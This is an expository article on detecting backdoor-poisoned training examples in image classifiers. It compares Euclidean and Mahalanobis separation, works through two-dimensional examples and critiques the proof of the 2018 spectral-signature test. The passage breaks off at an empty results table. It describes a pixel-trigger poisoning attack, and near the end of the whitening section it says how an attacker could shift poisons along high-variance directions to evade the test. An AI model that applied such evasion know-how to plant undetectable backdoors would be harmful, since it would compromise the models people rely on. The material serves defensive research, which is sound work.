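# Mahalanobis and Euclidean separation as conditions for detecting poisoned representations

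## Poisoned representations and two ways to measure their distance from clean ones

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a small number of tampered examples to a machine-learning model's training set. Each example contains a trigger, such as a coloured pixel in a photograph, and is labelled with a target class that the attacker has chosen. The trained model assigns the target class to most inputs that contain the trigger. It handles ordinary inputs as well as a model trained on clean data would, so testing it on ordinary data does not reveal the attack.

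One family of defences searches the training set for a group of examples whose representations in the trained network lie apart from those of the rest of their class. Whether a group lies apart depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line length. Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, scales length by the spread of the data in each direction, so the two can differ by a large factor.

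### Trucks labelled "deer"

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, describe a simple attack on it. The attacker takes pictures of trucks, sets one pixel at a fixed place to a fixed colour, and adds the pictures to the training set under the label "deer". With 250 poisoned images, the attack left the network with 92% accuracy on clean test images and succeeded on 89% of test images that carried the trigger. The target class then holds 5,250 training images, so the poison share ε, the fraction of the class's training examples that are poisoned, is 4.8%. (Hayase and colleagues divide by the 5,000 clean images and write 5%.)

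Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe what the attacker and defender can do. The attacker has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but the user trains the network. The defender has all the data and the trained network, but no mark distinguishes a poisoned "deer" from a real one. In the setting that Hayase and colleagues assume, the defender also has no set of images known to be clean.

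The "deer" class now contains two groups: real deer, which the network labels from the features of deer, and poisoned trucks, which it labels from the features of trucks combined with the pixel. The final output is the same for both, but the intermediate steps of the computation should differ. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds a defence on this difference. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations. The list at a chosen layer is the input's representation, a vector h with d entries. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, d is 4,096.

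Poisoned images are harder to detect from their raw pixels than from their representations, because the trigger changes a single pixel while photographs of deer differ from one another in background, pose and light at every pixel. Tran and colleagues ran their detection method directly on the images and found the signal too weak, even without the random flips and shifts usually applied during training. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then split each class into two clusters. On raw pixels, the clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned with 58.6% accuracy, little better than chance. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, was 15.8%. On activations, both figures were close to 100%. With a third of each class poisoned, accuracy on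 raw pixels rose to 90.8%, so representations help most when few examples are poisoned.

The defence *SCRUB-FL* (2026) rests on the same account of what training does. It attributes the separation to the shared trigger, which makes the representations of poisoned examples more similar to one another than to those of clean examples in the same class.

### Mean shift and spread

Let μ be the mean of the clean representations in the target class. The mean shift Δ is the vector from μ to the mean of the poisoned representations. A defender cannot compute Δ without knowing which examples are poisoned. The defender can compute the mean of the whole class, μ + εΔ, but in the truck example it lies less than a twentieth of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned one.

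The clean representations may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a single number can't describe their spread. The clean covariance Σ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of activations i and j, with each activation's variance on the diagonal. For any unit vector u, the projections u·h of the clean representations have variance uᵀΣu.

Some directions are special. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Σu = λu, and the number λ, its eigenvalue, is the variance along that direction. A covariance matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, u₁, u₂ and so on, usually listed with the largest eigenvalue first. *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) gives the geometric picture: the data form a cloud in the shape of an ellipsoid, and the eigenvectors are its axes. For any other direction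 u, the variance is a weighted average of the eigenvalues:

uᵀΣu = λ₁(u·u₁)² + λ₂(u·u₂)² + …

The weights add up to one, so no direction can have more variance than λ₁. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) uses this fact to show that the leading eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance.

To find the top singular vector, a defender subtracts the class mean from every representation in the class, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes the matrix's singular value decomposition. The first right singular vector is the top eigenvector of the rows' covariance. Because the rows include the poisons, this is the covariance of the whole class, while Σ is the covariance of the clean part alone. The 2018 test of Tran and colleagues scores examples by their squared projection on the top singular vector, so it needs only the whole-class data. Any method that uses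 Σ must first estimate it from a contaminated sample.

### Two separations

The Euclidean separation of poisoned from clean representations is the length of the mean shift, ‖Δ‖. The Mahalanobis separation is

M = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

The formula is easier to read along the axes of the ellipsoid. Write aᵢ = Δ·uᵢ for the part of the shift that lies along the i-th eigenvector. Then

‖Δ‖² = a₁² + a₂² + …  and  M² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + …

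M is computed by dividing each component of the shift by the clean standard deviation in its direction, √λᵢ, before combining them. A shift of length 6 along an axis where clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 gives M = 0.6, so the poisons lie well inside the clean cloud. A shift of the same length along an axis with standard deviation 1 gives M = 6, and almost no clean example lies that far out. If the clean spread is the same in every direction, the two measures differ only by a constant factor. The more elongated the cloud, the more their ratio can vary with the direction of the shift. M always lies between ‖Δ‖ divided by the largest clean standard deviation and ‖Δ‖ divided by the smallest.

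Whitening connects the two. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, define it as multiplication by a matrix W that turns data with covariance Σ into data with variance one in every direction and no correlations. Any W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ will do. There are infinitely many, and they differ only by a rotation after the rescaling. The symmetric choice is the inverse square root Σ^(−1/2), which turns the data onto the axes of the ellipsoid, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and turns the data back. The whitened mean shift is WΔ, and its squared length is

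‖WΔ‖² = ΔᵀWᵀWΔ = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = M².

So Mahalanobis separation is Euclidean separation after whitening with the clean covariance, whichever whitening matrix one picks.

M is the largest number of clean standard deviations by which any single projection can separate the clean and poisoned means. Along a direction u, the means differ by |u·Δ|, and the clean standard deviation is √(uᵀΣu). Since u·Δ equals (Σ^(1/2)u)·(Σ^(−1/2)Δ), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths) caps the ratio of these two quantities at M, and the direction Σ⁻¹Δ attains the cap. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses the same argument to find the direction most sensitive to a trigger. For two equally large groups with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and a common covariance, the best possible dividing line sorts 84% of examples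 correctly at M = 2 and about 98% at M = 4. The Euclidean length of Δ alone does not determine these percentages, because the overlap between the groups also depends on their spread.

A defender who has verified clean data can use an example's Mahalanobis distance from the clean mean as its suspicion score. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) covers a defence of this kind. Without such data, the defender needs a robust covariance estimate, which is an estimate of Σ that a few poisoned examples cannot distort.

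### Coordinates that the network's behaviour does not fix

There is a more principled argument for Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the next layer first multiplies the representation h by a weight matrix B. If we replace every h by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and B by BA⁻¹, the product is still BA⁻¹Ah = Bh, so every later step of the network is unchanged. The simplest case is multiplying a single activation by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a choice of description that has no observable effect.

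The change turns the mean shift into AΔ and the clean covariance into AΣAᵀ. The new squared Euclidean separation is ΔᵀAᵀAΔ, which can be almost anything, depending on A. The new squared Mahalanobis separation is

(AΔ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(AΔ) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

the old one. The top singular vector fares like Euclidean length: stretch any direction far enough and it becomes the direction of greatest variance. Two networks with identical outputs on every input, one of them backdoored exactly as badly as the other, could thus give opposite results in a test that relies on the top direction of the raw data.

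Cain tried such changes on trained networks. In a small image classifier for CIFAR-10, a moderate transformation left the network's prediction the same on every test image but changed which representations were closest to each other by angle. Each image's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation had an average Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members of either list) of 0.72, which means roughly eight of the ten neighbours stayed the same. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the Euclidean inner product with one derived from the representations themselves, but does so to find interpretable units inside networks.

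Seddik and Seddik prove a related result for backdoors in a simplified model. They show that whitening the data and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the training loss, the accuracy on clean inputs or the attack's success rate. In that model, at least, a trigger's effect depends on its Mahalanobis size.

### What raw length may still reveal

The algebra is correct, but it applies to any network someone could write down, while a defender deals with networks produced by training. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point in a related debate about how to compare the representations of two networks. Rescaling inputs or activations affects training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions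 of largest input variance. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of large variance, which would be hard to explain if the scale of each direction were arbitrary.

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) compares the covariance of the representations with that of the gradients, which measure how strongly the loss (the error that training reduces) responds to a small change in each activation. In the last layers of an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two covariance matrices passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. Directions with high variance therefore tended to be ones that affect the loss. The proposed mechanism is a balance between noise in the gradients, which expands the representation, and weight decay, a penalty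 on large weights, which contracts it. The theory covers only fully connected layers, and the match is weaker in early layers. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) reports a compatible pattern using a related measure, with alignment between representation and task that is poor in random networks, emerges during training and is higher in later layers.

A backdoor trigger helps reduce the training loss because it predicts the label of every poisoned example. Tran and colleagues therefore expect training to amplify the trigger's signal. If they are right, a large Euclidean shift between the clean and poisoned means is itself a sign that the model has learned a shortcut. Whitening would remove some of this evidence by giving low-variance directions, which training is not expected to amplify, the same weight as high-variance ones.

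This objection is weaker within a single class. Ziyin and colleagues measured variance over all classes together, and much of that variance comes from differences between classes, such as deer, trucks and ships. The defender examines only the "deer" class, where the leading directions may reflect only how deer pictures differ from one another. If training increases the mean shift without increasing the variance of the clean deer representations along it, M grows too, and whitening removes none of the increase.

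Whitening becomes uninformative when there are too few examples for the number of activations. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a representation has at least as many activations as examples, no similarity measure that ignores invertible linear changes can distinguish one full-rank representation from another. Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem. If a class has fewer examples than activations, and one computes the covariance from those same examples and inverts it on the directions they span, then, barring coincidences in the data, every example is equally far from the mean. With 5,250 images and 4,096 activations, the "deer" class is not far from that limit. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only a limited number of directions, those with the largest raw variance, and whiten within them, so their defence also relies on raw scale.

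A defender who knew which examples were poisoned could compute Δ, estimate Σ from the clean examples and project all the representations onto Σ⁻¹Δ. Without labels, the defender must use the variation of the whole class to find a direction that reveals the poison, and that variation includes the natural variety of 5,000 deer as well as the shift caused by 250 trucks. How large must the mean shift be for this to work at a given poison share, and does the answer depend on its Euclidean length or on its size relative to the clean spread?

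## A two-dimensional example: when the top direction points at the poisons

Two activations per example are enough to show when the raw test depends on Euclidean length and when it depends on M. Suppose a class holds 5,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned, so ε = 0.05. The clean representations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, so their standard deviations are 10 and 1. The clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian with the same covariance, but the attack shifts the poisons' mean by Δ.

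### How much variance the poisons add

The top singular vector depends on the covariance of the whole class, so we first need to know how the poisons change it. Put the clean mean at the origin. The class mean is then εΔ. Measured from there, the clean mean lies at −εΔ and the poisoned mean at (1−ε)Δ. Weighting each group by its share, the gap between the two means adds

(1−ε)·ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε·(1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ = ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

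to the covariance within the groups, where ΔΔᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th components of Δ. Tran and colleagues carry out the same computation and allow the two groups different covariances. When the covariances are equal, the whole class has covariance

Σ + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ,

and its variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu + ε(1−ε)(u·Δ)².

At ε = 0.05, the factor ε(1−ε) is 0.0475, so a shift of length 6 adds 0.0475 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance along its direction. This is much smaller than the squared shift of 36 because variance is an average over the whole class, and only 5% of the class is poisoned.

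### Alignment and separation

Suppose that Δ lies along an eigenvector of Σ where the clean variance is λ. The poisons raise the variance in that direction to λ + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² and leave it unchanged in every direction at right angles to the shift. The top singular vector lies along the shift only if

λ + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > the largest clean variance in any direction.

This is the alignment requirement. If it fails, the top singular vector is perpendicular to Δ. Clean and poisoned examples then have the same mean along that vector, and in this two-dimensional case the same distribution, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

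Alignment only ensures that the test will score examples along the right line. The separation requirement is that the two groups also lie apart on that line, so the shift must span several standard deviations of the clean examples, measured in the shift's direction. For a shift along an eigenvector, this number of standard deviations, ‖Δ‖/√λ, equals M. If the shift is three standard deviations, a threshold halfway between the means would put about 317 of the 4,750 clean examples on the poisons' side, more than there are poisons. If it is six standard deviations, the threshold would put about 6 clean examples there.

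*Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) gives an exact form of the alignment requirement. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by the variance of the data along them, finds the direction that best separates two Gaussian groups with a common covariance exactly when Δ is an eigenvector of Σ, with eigenvalue λ, and λ(1 + ε(1−ε)M²) exceeds the second-largest eigenvalue of the covariance of all the data. When Δ is an eigenvector, M² = ‖Δ‖²/λ, so this expression is the left-hand side of the inequality above.

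A common shorthand, that the shift must exceed the clean variance along its direction, leaves out alignment. It also compares a length with a squared length, though that is easy to fix. Informal descriptions of the test encourage this omission. In their introduction, Tran and colleagues describe means that are well separated "relative to the variance of the populations" without naming a direction, although their formal condition bounds the variance in every direction. *SCRUB-FL* assumes alignment when it says that the similarity of the poisoned representations creates a dominant outlier direction in the covariance.

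### A shift across the wide axis

Let Δ = (0, 6). The clean standard deviation along the second axis is 1, so M = 6, which comfortably meets the separation requirement. The shorthand also holds, even in a strict version, because the poisons add 1.71 to the variance along that axis, more than the clean variance of 1. This raises the variance there to 2.71, but the variance along the first axis is still 100. The top singular vector is therefore the first axis, along which the poisons are indistinguishable from the clean points.

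The raw test works only if the second-axis variance exceeds 100, which requires 1 + 0.0475‖Δ‖² > 100, or a shift longer than about 46. The top direction changes abruptly at that length. With a shift of 45, it is still the first axis and the scores are useless. With a shift of 47, it is the second axis, and the poisons lie 47 standard deviations from the clean mean. The change is more gradual in a finite sample. The critical length is 100 if only 1% of the class is poisoned and about 20 if half is, so the raw test would miss a shift of 6 at any poison share.

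Whitening with the clean covariance divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances of the whole class become 1 and 2.71, and the top direction is now the second axis.

Statisticians knew this configuration long before it was used to poison neural networks. In *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, Brubaker and Vempala (2008) call the high-dimensional version "parallel pancakes", meaning two groups that are wide in every direction but one and lie a short distance apart along the thin one. A plane separates them easily, but the guarantees for spectral methods at the time required a gap that grew with the width of the pancakes, even though that width doesn't affect how well the plane separates them.

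Davis, Díaz and Wang (2021), in *Clustering a mixture of Gaussians with unknown covariance*, use an example with the same hundredfold ratio of variances. The two group means are μ and −μ. The squared Euclidean length of μ divided by the largest variance is 1, which is too small for methods that rely on this ratio, while the squared Mahalanobis length of μ is 100. They also tested 1,000 images of T-shirts and tops and 1,000 of pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, projected onto the two directions of greatest variance. K-means, which groups points by Euclidean distance, put 44.8% of the images in the wrong group. Their own method, which needs only Mahalanobis separation, got 7.1% wrong. The two directions therefore contained enough information to tell most of the images apart, and k-means failed because it measured distance in raw units.

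### A shift along the wide axis

Now let Δ = (6, 0). The Euclidean separation is again 6, and the variance along the first axis rises from 100 to 101.71. Alignment holds because the top direction already pointed along this axis before the attack, so it would hold for any shift along the axis. But the clean standard deviation along the axis is 10, so the shift is only 0.6 standard deviations and the two groups overlap heavily.

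Whitening does not change this, because it shrinks the shift and the clean spread by the same factor of 10, which leaves M at 0.6. The variances of the whitened class are about 1.017 and 1. With 5,000 examples, a variance estimate has a standard error of about 2%, so a defender could not reliably tell the two apart. Even knowing the right axis would hardly help, because an example would have to lie 5.2 clean standard deviations from the clean mean, on the poisons' side, before it was more likely to be poisoned than clean. A class of 5,000 will almost never contain such an example. A more complex rule would not do better, because the optimal classifier for two Gaussian groups with a common covariance uses only the projection on Σ⁻¹Δ, as Radojičić and colleagues note.

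That argument assumes that the poisons spread out as widely as the clean examples. If a shared trigger made all 250 poisoned representations identical, the first-axis variance would be 0.95 × 100 + 1.71 = 96.71, lower than without any poisoning. A method that looks for dense clumps would find them easily, but a test based on high variance would still miss them, with or without whitening.

### A shift with a part along each axis

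Real shifts are unlikely to line up with an eigenvector. Let Δ = (20, 6), which is 20.9 long. The class covariance is then

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| **First axis** | 119 | 5.7 |
| **Second axis** | 5.7 | 2.71 |

and its top eigenvector is tilted only 2.8 degrees away from the first axis. Along it, the clean and poisoned means differ by 20.3 and the clean standard deviation is just under 10, so the raw direction gives a separation of about 2 standard deviations. Many poisons would score highly, and so would many clean examples.

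The best direction, Σ⁻¹Δ = (0.2, 6), gives a much larger separation. M² = 20²/100 + 6²/1 = 40, so M is about 6.3. This direction is within two degrees of the second axis, and nearly all of the separation comes from the short component of the shift. The second axis alone gives 6 standard deviations, and including the long component raises this to 6.3.

Even a defender who knew Δ exactly would get a separation of only 2.2 by projecting onto it, the line that joins the two means. Brubaker and Vempala illustrate the same point with a drawing in which the best separating direction is far from the line that joins the means. In their proof sketch, Tran and colleagues describe a multiple of Δ as the ideal direction. That is right when the clean spread is the same in every direction, or when only a single upper bound on it is known, but not for an elongated cloud.

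A larger shift increases the raw separation but still leaves it well below M, the separation along the best direction. At three times the length, Δ = (60, 18), the raw direction gives about 6.3 standard deviations, which the best direction already gave at (20, 6), while M has risen to 19. As the shift grows further, the top singular vector turns towards Δ rather than the best direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, so the raw separation never exceeds about a third of M.

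The practical effect is easiest to see by counting. Suppose the defender discards the 375 examples with the highest scores, one and a half times the number of poisons, which is the rule that Tran and colleagues use. Picking 375 examples at random would catch about 19 poisons. The expected catches are:

| Mean shift | ‖Δ‖ | M | Separation along the raw top direction | Poisons caught, raw | Poisons caught, whitened |
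|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 19 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30 of 250 | 30 of 250, at best |
| (20, 6) | 20.9 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 123 of 250 | 250 of 250 |

Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, warned against keeping only the directions of largest variance before looking for groups in data. This was common practice, and the raw test relies on the same habit. Chang proved that, for a mixture of two Gaussian groups, these directions need not contain more of the distance between the groups than the other directions. One of Chang's generated data sets has its information in the directions with the largest and the smallest variance, much like the (20, 6) case.

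### Fisher's discriminant, found without labels

The direction Σ⁻¹Δ is Fisher's linear discriminant. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher looked for the weighted sum of several measurements that best distinguishes two groups, by maximising the differences between the groups relative to the variation within them. In a follow-up, Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, connected this with the work of Mahalanobis. The discriminant gives the direction of one population from another, and Mahalanobis's quantity gives the distance. (Mahalanobis also divided the squared distance by the number of measurements, a convention that M does not follow.)

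By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this direction separates the means by M clean standard deviations, the most that any projection can. To find it in whitened data, write h′ = Σ^(−1/2)h for a whitened representation and Δ′ = Σ^(−1/2)Δ for the whitened shift, whose length is M, and project a whitened example onto Δ′:

Δ′·h′ = ΔᵀΣ^(−1/2)Σ^(−1/2)h = (Σ⁻¹Δ)·h.

So the best projection of the whitened data is Fisher's projection of the raw data.

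So far the defender would need Δ, and therefore labels. PCA removes the need for them. After whitening with the clean covariance, the whole class has covariance

I + ε(1−ε)Δ′Δ′ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is exactly 1 in every direction at right angles to Δ′ and 1 + ε(1−ε)M² along Δ′. Whenever the shift is not zero, the top singular vector of the whitened class therefore lies along Δ′, and the scores are squared values of Fisher's discriminant. Δ no longer has to be an eigenvector of Σ, and the alignment requirement holds automatically. In the (20, 6) case the whitened shift is (2, 6), and the variance along it is 1 + 0.0475 × 40 = 2.9.

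The same result in raw coordinates shows what the two tests do differently. For any direction u,

(variance of the whole class along u) / (clean variance along u) = 1 + ε(1−ε) × (standardised mean difference along u)².

PCA on whitened data picks the u that maximises this ratio, and therefore the standardised difference. PCA on raw data maximises only the numerator, which a large clean variance can make large even if the poisons contribute nothing to it. Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher discriminant subspace*, describe PCA on raw data as a method that only rarely recovers Fisher's direction.

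### What the defender must know or estimate

The derivation requires the clean covariance, which a defender without labels does not have. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class instead would set the variance to 1 in every direction, including Δ′, so PCA could not single out any direction.

Other statistics can locate Fisher's direction without Σ. Radojičić and colleagues study kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for any Gaussian. When the smaller group makes up less than about 21% of the data, Fisher's direction has the highest kurtosis. For the shift (0, 6), the kurtosis is 3 along the first axis, where the variance is very large, and about 9 along the second. Becquart and colleagues find the same direction by comparing the covariance matrix with a second matrix built from fourth powers.

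These methods work well in two dimensions, but the difficulty grows quickly with the number of activations d. For two groups of equal size, Davis and colleagues give a fast algorithm that needs on the order of d² examples. They conjecture that with substantially fewer, no fast algorithm beats random guessing when the Mahalanobis separation is large and the Euclidean separation is small. The truck example has 4,096 activations, so d² is about 17 million, far more than the 5,250 images in the "deer" class. This comparison is only a rough guide because backdoor poisoning produces very unequal groups.

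Even when Σ is known, the sample size limits which shifts can be detected. The calculations above use exact variances, but in a finite sample some direction always has a large variance by chance. *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (2026) points out that a mean shift below the BBP threshold (after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché) does not produce an eigenvalue that stands out from the rest. For whitened Gaussian data with n examples, the shift must satisfy ε(1−ε)M² > √(d/n). With two activations and 5,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.02. The shift (0, 6) gives 1.71, well above the threshold, while (6, 0) gives 0.017, which is below it. With the dimensions of the truck example, M would have to exceed about 4.4 even if the defender knew the true clean covariance. Reducing the number of directions before whitening lowers this minimum, provided that the remaining directions still contain the shift.

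### Which shifts whitening brings out

Whitening with the clean covariance reveals a shift that large clean variance in another direction had hidden. It does not help with a shift along the high-variance direction, because it scales the shift and the spread of the clean examples in that direction by the same factor.

A trigger of a given length has a smaller Mahalanobis length along directions in which the data vary more. Here, a trigger of length 1 has Mahalanobis length 0.1 along the first axis, where the data vary most, and 1 along the second. Seddik and Seddik, who measure a trigger's strength by its Mahalanobis length, state the reverse. They remark that this length is large when the trigger points along directions in which the data already vary, so that the trigger is "hidden in the noise".

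How much a defender gains from whitening therefore depends on the direction in which real poisons shift the representations. *Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise* has a theorem on this for a signal in noise of unequal variance.

That 2018 paper defines a signal-to-noise ratio as the largest variance of the signal in any direction divided by the largest variance of the noise. It proves that whitening increases this ratio when the signal's directions have no special relation to the noise. For a single mean shift, whitening multiplies the ratio by the largest clean variance times M²/‖Δ‖². This factor is 100 for the shift (0, 6), about 9 for (20, 6) and exactly 1 for (6, 0). It averages about 50 over all directions in the plane.

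Training produces a backdoor's shift, and an attacker may try to influence it, so its direction is not random. Hayase and colleagues report that in real data the direction that separates the poisons commonly has low variance, and that this is why the raw test failed under most of the attacks they tried. This corresponds to the (0, 6) case, where whitening helps most. To evade the whitened test as well, an attacker would have to move the poisons along directions in which clean examples already differ widely, and keep the shift short compared with that spread.

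## The 2018 spectral-signature test on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues presented the spectral-signature test at NeurIPS in 2018. Existing methods for learning from data with outliers were designed to protect a model's overall accuracy, and the ones Tran and colleagues tried on backdoor attacks did not reliably find the poisons. The new test uses a different idea, taken from robust statistics, the study of estimation when an adversary controls part of the sample. It uses the representations without whitening them.

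### The algorithm

The defender needs the training set, a network to train on it and an upper bound on the number of poisons. The steps are:

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poisons included.
2. For each class, compute the representation of every example and subtract the class mean.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred representations.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on v.
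5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from the class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons.
6. Train a new network from a fresh random start on the remaining data.

The score is squared because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the defender can't know which end of the line the poisoned examples are on. Removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples allows for clean examples that outscore some of them.

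The defender doesn't know the target class, so the algorithm removes examples from every class. If the defender assumes there are 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. That is 3,750 of 50,250 training images, and at least 3,500 of them are clean. In the experiments, this barely reduced accuracy, and the retrained networks still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly.

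### A sufficient condition on Euclidean length

Lemma 3.1 of Tran and colleagues gives a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Suppose the poison share ε is below one half, and both the clean and the poisoned representations have variance at most σ² in every direction (in matrix notation, both covariances are at most σ²I). If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the score has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisons below it.

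In the lemma, σ² is at least the largest clean variance in any direction, including directions unrelated to the poisons. The condition therefore compares the Euclidean length of the shift with the spread of the clean data in its widest direction. In the two-dimensional example, the variance along the wide axis is 100, so σ² is at least 100 and the lemma requires a shift of length at least 110, whatever its direction. The shift across the wide axis, which whitening reveals, has length 6 and is far too short to satisfy the lemma.

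Any attack that satisfies the lemma's condition is also very well separated in Mahalanobis terms. Since M is at least ‖Δ‖/σ, such an attack has M of at least √(6/ε), which is about 11 at a poison share of 5%. However, many attacks with a large M do not satisfy the condition.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the method "most natural" when a backdoor creates a feature direction that poisoned examples share and clean examples of the same class lack. This description covers the kind of shift the test looks for but not how long the shift must be.

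### The proof and its constants

The proof starts from the same class covariance as the two-dimensional example, but gives the poisons a covariance of their own, Σₚ:

(1−ε)Σ + εΣₚ + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Along the direction of Δ, the last term alone contributes a variance of ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². The top singular vector v has at least as much variance as any other direction, so the variance along v is at least that large. But the first two terms can contribute no more than σ² to it. Hence

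ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)²,

and rearranging gives

(v·Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

This alignment step shows that a long enough shift forces the top singular vector to point partly along it. The exact alignment requirement is weaker in the two-dimensional example because there we knew the clean variance in each direction. With ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε and ε below one half, the right-hand side is at least 4σ²/ε. Tran and colleagues give 2σ²/ε, which is true but too weak for the next step.

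That step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that for any distribution with variance at most σ², at most a fraction σ²/t² lies further than t from the mean. This fraction is ε when t = σ/√ε. If the two means lie 2σ/√ε apart on the line, a threshold halfway between them therefore leaves at most a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. This requires a squared gap of 4σ²/ε, which the alignment step provides. With the printed 2σ²/ε, a threshold σ/√ε from the clean mean bounds the share of missed poisons only by about 5.8ε.

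The printed proof also omits a factor of 1−2ε, where ε is the poison share. The algorithm measures distance from the class mean and ignores the sign. If s = |v·Δ| is the gap between the clean and poisoned means along v, the clean mean lies εs from the class mean and the poisoned mean lies (1−ε)s from it on the other side. The two typical distances therefore differ by (1−2ε)s, but the proof uses s. With the factor restored, the proof works with the constant 6 only up to a poison share of about 5%. It barely holds for 250 poisons among 5,250 examples, and for 500 among 5,500 the constant has to rise to about 7.1.

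The lemma itself is false at larger poison shares. In a one-dimensional counterexample, σ = 1 and ε = 0.2, so the required shift is √30, or about 5.48. A fifth of the clean examples lie at −2 and the rest at 0.5, which gives mean 0 and variance 1. The poisons have the same distribution shifted by 5.48, so a fifth lie at 3.48 and the rest at 5.98. The class mean is then 1.10. A fifth of the clean examples are 3.10 from that mean, while a fifth of the poisons are only 2.38 from it, so any threshold on this distance misclassifies at least a fifth of one group or the other.

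Tran and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the constants and that different ones would not change the interpretation. That's fair for small poison shares, because whatever the constants, the required length grows in proportion to σ/√ε, where σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction.

The lemma does not guarantee that the removal rule catches every poison. Tran and colleagues write that removing the top fraction ε of points essentially guarantees this, but the lemma allows almost a fraction ε of the clean examples to score above the threshold, which is about as many examples as there are poisons. With 250 poisons, up to 238 clean images could outscore all of them. Removing 375 images, 1.5 times the number of poisons, would then catch only 137 of them, a little over half. To guarantee nearly complete removal in the worst case, the rule would have to discard about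 twice as many images as there are poisons. The factor of 1.5 worked in the experiments because the real representations separated poisons from clean images better than the lemma guarantees.

### Why outliers that move the mean leave a trace

The lemma is a special case of a more general principle, which Jerry Li, one of the authors of the 2018 paper, taught in the University of Washington's *Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2025) course. The lecture notes, the University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), prove it without any assumption about the shape of the outliers. If the clean data have variance at most C in every direction and an adversary corrupts a fraction ε, then

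distance between the clean mean and the overall mean ≤ (√(2Cε) + √(ελ)) / (1−ε),

where λ is the top eigenvalue of the covariance of all the data. To move the mean a long way, outliers must make λ large, and the eigenvector that goes with it gives a direction in which they have too much influence. A small λ certifies that the mean is still roughly right.

That certificate is more useful for estimating a mean than for finding a backdoor. An estimate of the mean can tolerate outliers that barely move it, but poisons can install a backdoor while barely moving the class mean. With 250 poisons among 5,250 images, even a shift of 11σ, about the length the lemma requires, moves the class mean by only about half of σ. A shorter shift may not change λ enough to reveal the poisons, and the theorem doesn't rule out a working backdoor in that case.

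### Removing poisons from CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a residual network (ResNet), a standard design for image classification. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones of a target class, so ε was 4.8% or 9.1%. The trigger was a pixel, an X or an L, and its position and colour were mostly random. The table gives their main results. "Success" is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the target class, and the last column gives this share for a network trained without poisoned images.

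| Target class | 250 poisons: success before | Poisons left | Success after | 500 poisons: success before | Poisons left | Success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
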